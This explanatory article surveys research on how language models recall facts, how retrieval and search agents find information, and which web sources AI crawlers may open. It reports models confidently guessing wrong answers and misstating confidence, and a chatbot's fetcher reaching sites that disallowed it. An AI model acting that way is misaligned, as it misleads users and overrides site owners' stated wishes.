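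Scores on the rarest topics are low even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 works in the index. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. Using the rounded values above, the estimate is about 33 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest fitted model, which has 405 billion parameters.

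Small models often invented references when they could not recall real ones. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

Frequency also affects which parts of a record a model gets right. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Accuracy began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. It learned titles and first authors at the lowest citation counts but needed many more citations to learn journals and page numbers. Publication years were unreliable at every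 citation count.

### Facts must be stored, but skills compress

If a model has to store each fact separately, better training methods should help less with facts than with reasoning. Bojie Li tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with 1,400 questions about facts that no one could work out from other facts, such as the founding year of a particular university or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

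Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for instance, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared size with score across 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

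Model size explained 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Some of this fit comes from how Li chose the questions, since the sorting discarded any that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed. But the fit is almost as close on SimpleQA, a factual test that Li did not design, across the ten models with published scores. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number predicted the score better than the number in use, which suggests that the facts are spread across all the parameters.

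Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data are also consistent with a gain of up to 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

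The difference comes from what a model has to store. It can answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" without having seen the answer, because one multiplication procedure covers every such question. A better training method can teach that procedure using fewer parameters. The model can't work out the museum's founding year from a procedure or from other museums' founding years, so it must store those 9 bits or look the year up.

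This helps explain how small models can improve so quickly at mathematics and programming while remaining poor sources of obscure facts. Other researchers have estimated that models' capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had grown at that rate, Li's test should have shown a gain of about 1.3 points a month, ten times the observed gain.

Li also found that fame helps less with dates than with names. For institutions and places with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. For the most obscure, they gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, most of which don't mention when it opened. Models recalled the founding years of museums about 10 percentage points less often than expected from the museums'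 prominence.

### Facts that most models are missing

The tests so far rely mainly on English questions and on subjects with some international presence. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Each fact had separately written questions in Arabic and English, and each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of a model's valid answers were correct, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

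Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts from the most-viewed articles, at least 58% were unknown for every model. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers, so the true shares of unknown facts are somewhat lower, but its overall error rate of 5% to 13% was too small to change the overall result.

Moving from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to the 31-billion-parameter version nearly doubled the share of known facts in Arabic, from 6.5% to 12.9%, but more than 80% were still unknown.

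Asking a different model would seldom have helped either. If a fact was unknown to one model, it was also unknown to a model from another family 76% to 99% of the time. The overlap between two models' unknown facts (the number unknown to both divided by the number unknown to at least one) ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

The title's claim that ignorance is shared and knowledge is private needs qualifying. Two models that each missed a random 80% of the facts would have an overlap of 0.67 by chance. The overlaps in unknown facts were 0.07 to 0.29 above chance, while those in known facts were 5 to 12 times what chance would produce. Most of the overlap in unknown facts therefore comes from how little any of the models knew. The rest is consistent with developers training on similar web text with similar gaps.

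Longer reasoning made little difference. Letting Gemma 4 12B reason before answering raised its share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Changing the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times longer and raised its share of known facts in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. This comparison is rough because nearly half of the attempts at the high setting ran out of space before reaching an answer. Both models wrote about twice as much reasoning on unknown facts as on known ones, and almost all of it led to a wrong answer.

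Calderon and colleagues found reasoning much more useful, but they measured its effect on facts that a model demonstrably had in its parameters. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, but it can't supply a missing one. Aijaz and colleagues think that most of their unknown facts are missing from the parameters, because for 91–98% of them the models failed to give the right answer in all eight attempts. Unlike Calderon and colleagues, they did not prompt the models with the original article, so some of these facts may be stored even though the models couldn't recall them.

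### Memorised books

Although a model can't retain the wording of most of its corpus, it can retain some texts almost completely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether commercial models could reproduce several well-known books nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.5% of George Orwell's *1984* and 92.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 74.0% of the Harry Potter book, Grok 3 reproduced 69.0%, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.9%.

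These figures are compatible with the capacity estimates, because one novel is tiny compared with a large model. The Harry Potter book has about 82,000 words. At one bit per byte, it would take up roughly 440,000 bits, or the capacity of about 120,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each. A large model has room for many such books, but it must be trained on a text repeatedly to memorise it. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on a large body of web text without duplicates, the models completed passages from that text no better than passages outside it. Popular books, by contrast, can appear in a corpus in many copies and quotations.

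Fame doesn't guarantee memorisation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced only 2.0% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and 0.1% of Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. But a low figure doesn't prove that the text is absent from the parameters. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.9% of the first Harry Potter book, mostly because it wrote only about 4,300 words, of which about 3,200 matched.

### The reversal curse

A model may also recall a fact in only one direction, which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model can state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

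This probably happens because models learn by predicting what comes next. A sentence that begins with "Oasis" and ends with "the Boardwalk club" trains a model to produce the club's name after the band's, but not the reverse. Similarly, if the article about the fishing museum gives its name before the year, the model may learn to recall the year when given the museum's name without learning to name the museum when given the year.

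Calderon and colleagues found that models have often encoded information they fail to recall. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. Similarly, the share of facts that the leading models had encoded was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

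This complicates the frequency results. Smith and colleagues measured whether models could produce a reference, and a model may have stored references it couldn't produce. For someone using the model without tools, the outcome is the same whether the model never stored the reference or stored it but can't produce it, unless the model reasons for longer or gets a more helpful question.

### Why models guess

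The model in the museum example gave a definite but wrong year when it could have said it didn't know. Models often make this mistake with dates. In Li's test, they gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

Training encourages a model to guess details it hasn't retained. In ordinary text, a year usually follows the words "The museum opened in", so a model that hasn't retained the right year still gives most of the probability to plausible years. Niimi notes that later training on people's ratings can strengthen this tendency, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident answers.

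Tests can reward guessing too. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w points and declining to answer scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average:

expected score = p − w(1 − p)

Guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has some chance of being right and the test doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing helps only when the probability of being right is above one half. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on a test without penalties will tend to favour the version that guesses.

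Li's test has no penalty for wrong answers, which puts more cautious models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, version 4.7 scored 67.6% and version 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the decline mainly to the later versions refusing to answer more often, rather than to a loss of knowledge.

In the Arab culture test, Gemma 4 12B answered 8.5% of the Arabic questions correctly and 90.3% wrongly, and declined to answer only 1.1%. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside a model just before it began to answer. Given one fact the model knew and one it didn't, the classifier correctly told them apart 92% of the time for Gemma, and 89% and 95% of the time for two other models. This comparison covered only clear cases, leaving out facts that a model sometimes got right. Still, the result suggests that models often guess even when their internal state contains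 usable information about what they don't know.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on the language. Llama 3.1 8B expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but only 5.0% in English. A confident answer in English is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

### Recent closed-book scores

A closed-book test allows no searching and no supplied documents. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built one from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each of its 1,094 questions has at least two answers that reliable sources support. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, for example, and others as 27 August. The researchers tested 32 models, including these:

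| Model | All supported answers (%) | Only some of them (%) | None, or a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 22.5 | 53.0 | 24.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.0 | 60.7 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.9 | 42.5 | 51.7 |

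The last column combines wrong answers with failures to answer, so it doesn't show how often each model guessed. The leading models nearly always gave at least one supported answer, but gave the full set only about half the time. Models were more likely to give both versions of a fact when the less common version appeared in more documents.

The low failure rates at the top of the table partly reflect the choice of subjects, because many people have written about Mother Teresa. Gpt-oss-120B failed on 24.5% of these questions. In the test of Arab culture, 67% of the facts were unknown to the same model in English and 75% in Arabic.

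## How retrieval finds information and what it misses

A model that has not retained the museum's founding year can still give it if the system looks it up first. But the search may miss the newspaper article even though it is in the collection. Even if the article is added to the model's context, the model may still give the wrong year, 1948.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for a system that answered questions using passages it retrieved from a copy of Wikipedia. Most later systems have followed similar steps.

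The software first splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Short passages take up less room in the context, but a split can separate a fact from its subject. If one passage ends with the name of the fishing museum and the next begins "It opened in 1931", the second passage contains the year but doesn't identify the museum.

An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The length of the list is its dimension. The software stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores the passages by inner product:

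score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … (q is the question's list and d is the passage's)

Suppose each list had only two numbers. For a question at (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten.

Older search software compares words instead. The standard method, BM25, gives a document points for each word it shares with the question, and more points for rarer words. It is good at finding an unusual museum name, but it can't match "opened" with "inaugurated".

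Many current systems fetch more passages than they need and then reorder them with a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together. This takes far more computation than an inner product, but it picks up details that a single embedding loses. Re-ranking could move the newspaper article from 60th place to first, but it can't help if the article ranked 600th and the first search returned only 100 candidates.

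Finally, the model writes an answer with the passages in its context. Lewis and colleagues ran their model separately with each passage and combined the results:

P(answer) ≈ sum over passages of P(passage) × P(answer, given that passage)

Passages with higher scores get a larger weight, P(passage). If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.2 with the second, the total probability of "1931" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Current systems usually put all the passages into one context, which lets the model compare them.

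On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, RAG answered 44.5% correctly, using a model with 400 million parameters to write the answers. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, answered 34.5% correctly from memory. The advantage nearly disappeared on another set, WebQuestions, where RAG scored 45.2% and a version of T5 with extra training scored 44.7%. But Lewis and colleagues could also update RAG's knowledge without retraining, by swapping in a newer index.

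### The limit on fixed-size embeddings

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that an embedding of fixed dimension cannot return every possible combination of documents, however it is trained.

The smallest case has three documents and one dimension, so the documents are points on a line, with A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3. A query is also a number, and its inner product with a document is the two numbers multiplied together. If the query is positive, C scores highest and B comes second. If it is negative, A scores highest and B comes second. No query returns A and C as its top two. Suppose A and C describe two fishing museums and B describes a fish market. Someone who asks which museum is older needs A and C, but a search for two documents will always include the fish market.

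A second dimension solves the problem. If the three documents are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, each at distance 1, a query pointing midway between any two of them gives those two a score of 0.5 and the third a score of −1.

Larger collections need more dimensions. Suppose that a search over n documents should be able to return any set of k, and that every wanted document must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues showed that

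dimension ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof treats each query as a point on a sphere. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere of a given dimension.

A million documents, for example, form about 500 billion pairs. The natural logarithm of that number is 26.9, and with γ = 0.1 the denominator is 2.4, so the minimum is 12 dimensions. The same calculation gives these minimums:

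| Documents in the collection | Any 2 | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |
| 100 billion | 21 | 100 | 905 | 8,098 |

Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. By this measure, they have more than enough dimensions to retrieve every possible pair of documents, but not every possible set of 1,000. Answering the question about the museum's founding year takes only one document, so the limit barely affects it. The limit matters more for a request such as "every museum that opened in the 1930s and owns a boat", where the right documents may not share the themes that an embedding captures.

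The required dimension also grows slowly with the size of the collection. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to k · ln(n/k) is enough for nearly the widest possible margin between wanted and unwanted documents. This helps explain why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers can work for billions of documents. If no margin is required, roughly 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, but only if the numbers have unlimited precision.

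### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, from very simple material. Its 50,000 short documents each list things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", and each has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a pool of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

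The table gives the percentage of correct documents that each method found.

| Method | In the top 2 of 50,000 | In the top 100 of 50,000 | In the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many embeddings per document) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever (one embedding) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding (one embedding) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
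| Qwen3 Embedding (one embedding) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The questions themselves are easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 correctly when they and all 46 documents were in its context.

The proven limit can't explain most of these failures. When Weller and colleagues let software adjust the embeddings directly to fit the answers, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models in the table have 3,072 or more.

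Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept each model's document embeddings fixed and calculated how well the best possible query embeddings would do. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents. The models' own query embeddings mostly found less than half. On LIMIT, one Qwen3 model answered its training questions perfectly after further training, but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new questions.

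The documents could therefore be found, but the models failed to turn new questions into the right queries. Better training might fix this in some cases. However, Wikum and colleagues constructed a task for which a small network can produce perfect queries, yet a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

Methods that store many embeddings per document do much better. GTE-ModernColBERT stores one embedding per token, matches each token of the question with the most similar token in the document, and adds up the scores. After further training, it found 99.8% of the correct LIMIT documents for new questions in Wikum and colleagues' test. *No More K-means* (2026) reports that a more compact method of this type found 78.6% within the top five results. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for certain collections,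 a single embedding would have to be exponentially larger to match a set of embeddings. Storing many embeddings per document makes the index larger.

BM25 avoids the limit because it effectively gives each word in the vocabulary its own dimension. It also benefits when questions repeat the documents' wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

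### How search agents differ

Basic RAG searches once, using the question as written. A search agent can use what it finds to refine its query and search again. For the museum, it might start with "fishing museum opening year" and find a tourist page that mentions a recent anniversary. It could then search the regional newspaper for articles about the anniversary.

Developers can write fixed rules for these steps or train a model to choose them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes DeepResearcher, a system that learned to search by practising on the live web and receiving feedback on its results.

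*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated searching helps. It adapted BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. Each question combines several conditions and has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. An invented example is "Which coastal museum opened between 1925 and 1935, moved within 30 years and had a former ship's cook as its first curator?" No single page is likely to match all the conditions, so a searcher has to find candidates and test them one by one.

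BrowseComp uses the live web, which changes from day to day. Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They had OpenAI's o3 look for web pages that supported each known answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. This left 830 questions with about six evidence documents each. The rest of the collection is mostly similar but unhelpful pages. These 830 questions may be somewhat easier than the original set, because the researchers dropped questions they couldn't assemble the evidence for.

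Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows accuracy with BM25 and with a large Qwen3 embedding model, and the average number of searches with the embedding model.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with embeddings (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
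| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

Both models could use most of the evidence when they were given it, but couldn't find it themselves. With all the evidence documents in its context, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3 32B answered 83.3% correctly with the documents and 10.4% when it had to search for them.

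Repeated searching helped partly because the agents wrote better queries. When Chen and colleagues searched once with the full question and took the top 100 results, the embedding model found 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 retrieved a similar number of results, in about 22 searches of five documents each, and found 79.0%.

BM25 did worse here than embeddings, the reverse of the LIMIT result. BrowseComp's questions describe things indirectly, so they share few distinctive words with the evidence, while LIMIT's questions repeat the exact words in the documents. A developer therefore can't pick the better method without knowing what people will ask. Agents also don't always need an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the raw text with ordinary computer commands.

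Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening full documents also raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. For about one question in seven, the answer appeared only after the first 512 tokens in every document that contained it.

Embedding search did worse on a larger collection. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs to about 9.8 million documents, the share of the evidence that appeared in the embedding model's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the added documents may have been useful, since no one had checked them, but Qwen3 32B's accuracy with embeddings also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%. Its accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because more text gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Web search engines cover far larger collections than either of these.

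### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

Scores on the original BrowseComp have risen quickly. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 2025 scores of 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, both of which browse the web. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

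Changing the setup can shift a model's score by more than the gaps between the top models. Steel.dev's leaderboard gives GPT-5.6 Sol 92.2%, nearly two points more than OpenAI's later table. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents working together. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with different search providers in August 2026. Its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 turns of Perplexity search, scored 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%).

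A score above 90% shows that an agent can usually find an obscure fact when the web contains enough clues and the question has one definite answer, though the model may also have found the test's answers online (a later section covers such cases). *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that success on these questions doesn't carry over to long reports, which make many claims and have no single answer to check. A person who asks for a history of the fishing museum can't verify the whole report by checking that 1931 is right.

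### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Once the newspaper article is in the context, a model that learned the date as 1948 in training has two conflicting dates. It should usually use the article's date, but it might not.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, includes examples of mistakes by AI assistants. In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, but cited a source that gave the correct answer, Leo XIV. The model had probably relied on knowledge from its training, although the answer alone can't prove that.

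Copilot made the opposite mistake when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it about NATO. It answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately repeating a CBC article from 2023. But Sweden joined in 2024, and the alliance had 32 members by the time CBC asked. Always trusting retrieved text therefore would not work, and it would also help anyone who planted false pages for a model to find (a later section covers this).

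In a third example from the toolkit, Perplexity found nothing in one Georgian broadcaster's material about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute. It then wrote that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. Missing coverage is weak evidence that something didn't happen, especially if the search may have missed relevant pages.

Parametric knowledge can also make up for a poor search. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero on these questions.

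The same researchers saw their system use both memory and retrieval within one sentence when they asked it to write a quiz clue about the author Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved passage strongly influenced the system as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but the influence faded after the first word. Given only "The Sun", the version without retrieval completed the title from memory. So part of an answer can come from the model's parameters even when the system has retrieved the right page, and readers can't tell which part from a citation at the end of the sentence.

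### Finding a detail in a long context

Adding more passages makes the context more likely to contain the answer, but models tend to use long contexts less accurately, as the tests in the first section showed. Newer models do better on the simplest version of this problem. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the response to one of them. In contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

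MRCR tests whether a model can locate and copy the right text. It requires little interpretation, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can combine facts from many documents. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Surge AI's spreadsheet questions than on MRCR.

### Citations that don't support the answer

Search systems usually attach links to their answers so that users can check the claims. A link can fail because the page doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

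*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that AI systems invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also cites an earlier test in which the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search.

Tests of whether cited pages support a system's claims can overestimate its reliability if they leave out addresses that don't exist. Suppose a system invents 10% of the addresses it cites, and 90% of the real ones lead to pages that support its claims. Then only 81% of all its citations lead to a supporting page.

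Better search can improve citations too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4.1's cited documents that were among the checked evidence was 37.0% when it searched with BM25 and 58.5% when it searched with embeddings. With embeddings, o3 reached 91.8% and GPT-5 83.4%. These rates may be slightly low, because a cited document outside the checked evidence could still be relevant.

Failed searches also left some models overconfident. Chen and colleagues asked each model how likely its answer was to be right. With BM25, GPT-4.1 was right 14.6% of the time, and its stated confidence was typically off by about 69 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5. A user of GPT-4.1 would have had little warning that the search had failed.

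### Audits of AI search

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is one of the largest evaluations of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

They found a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources, unverifiable attributions, and links that didn't support the claim. 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, and 14% lacked important context. Some answers had more than one type of problem.

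| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant sourcing problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Gemini raises the average considerably, and without it about 34% of answers had a significant problem. The rate of sourcing problems may also be higher than in everyday use, because the prompts asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. An assistant that found nothing suitable there might overstate what a weak source supports or attribute a claim to the wrong source.

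The rate of problems varied widely with the type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The number of host countries was settled, while the death toll changed as reports came in. A system that can search recent reports still has to work out which one is current.

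Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times, or about 0.5%. In the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, the refusal rate was 3%. Over the same period, the share of the BBC's answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, even though the assistants refused less often. All the assistants have newer models now, so these rates may not apply to them.

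Other audits have looked at narrower problems. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) describes a more recent test, for which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse.

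## Which sources a deployed system may open

A search may return the newspaper article about the fishing museum, but the system may still be unable to read it. Access depends on technical ability and permission. A system has the technical ability to open a source if a request for it would bring back the contents. It has permission if both the people who control the source and the people who control the system allow the request. A system can have one without the other. Many site owners ask AI companies to stay away, but their servers would send the page to any program that requested it. A subscriber may be entitled to read an article that their AI assistant can't reach because it can't sign in.

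Three parties control which sources a deployed system may open. Site owners decide who may copy or read their pages, developers decide which requests their software will send, and users or their employers decide which private files a system can read.

### Robots.txt

Most site owners who have a preference about crawlers put it in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. The regional newspaper in the museum example might publish this one:

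```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

In the first rule, the newspaper asks GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to avoid the whole site. In the last rule, it asks all crawlers without a rule of their own to avoid the archive. OAI-SearchBot, which builds OpenAI's search index, has its own rule, and a named rule replaces the general one. This crawler may therefore read the archive too, which the newspaper might not have intended.

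The rules in a site's robots.txt file are requests. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard for robots.txt, which states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still get the page unless something else stops it.

The larger AI companies use separate names for separate purposes:

| Company | Collecting training text | Building a search index | Fetching a page for a user |
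|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A newspaper can therefore refuse to supply training text and still appear in search answers. Blocking a training crawler affects only future models, since existing ones keep what they learned, while blocking user fetches can change answers immediately. But as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, a page fetched for a user becomes part of a chat, and a company that trains on chats could then train on the page.

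Compliance also differs by purpose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Fetches made for users are more contested. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it, and that OpenAI's documentation explains why robots.txt may not stop it. Such a fetch arguably resembles a person opening the page in a browser, except that the person may never see the page or the advertisements that earn the publisher money.

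### How refusals spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The study used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's tokens as restricted if the robots.txt file fully barred at least one of several crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

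The share of tokens in the three corpora that were restricted rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the sites that contributed the most text, it rose from less than 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among news sites in this group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced names that sites could use to refuse AI training specifically.

These figures overstate the loss for any single developer, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted. Among the largest sites in C4, the restrictions covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. The corpora still contain the restricted text, because the crawls came before the restrictions. A developer that obeys the restrictions would lose new pages first, which would worsen the problem of outdated knowledge.

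Terms of service were stricter and restricted the use of 45–55% of the tokens in some way. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers don't follow these terms, though the terms might support a lawsuit.

Three later measurements cover different groups of sites. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the top 10,000, of which 6,368 returned a robots.txt file. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 software and finance startups. The table gives the percentage of each group that disallowed each type of crawler.

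| Sites | GPTBot | Common Crawl's CCBot | Search or user fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top million, 2025 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 6.5 (ChatGPT-User) |
| Top 10,000, 2026 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 6.7 (OAI-SearchBot) |
| 569 startups, 2026 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 (any of three search crawlers) |

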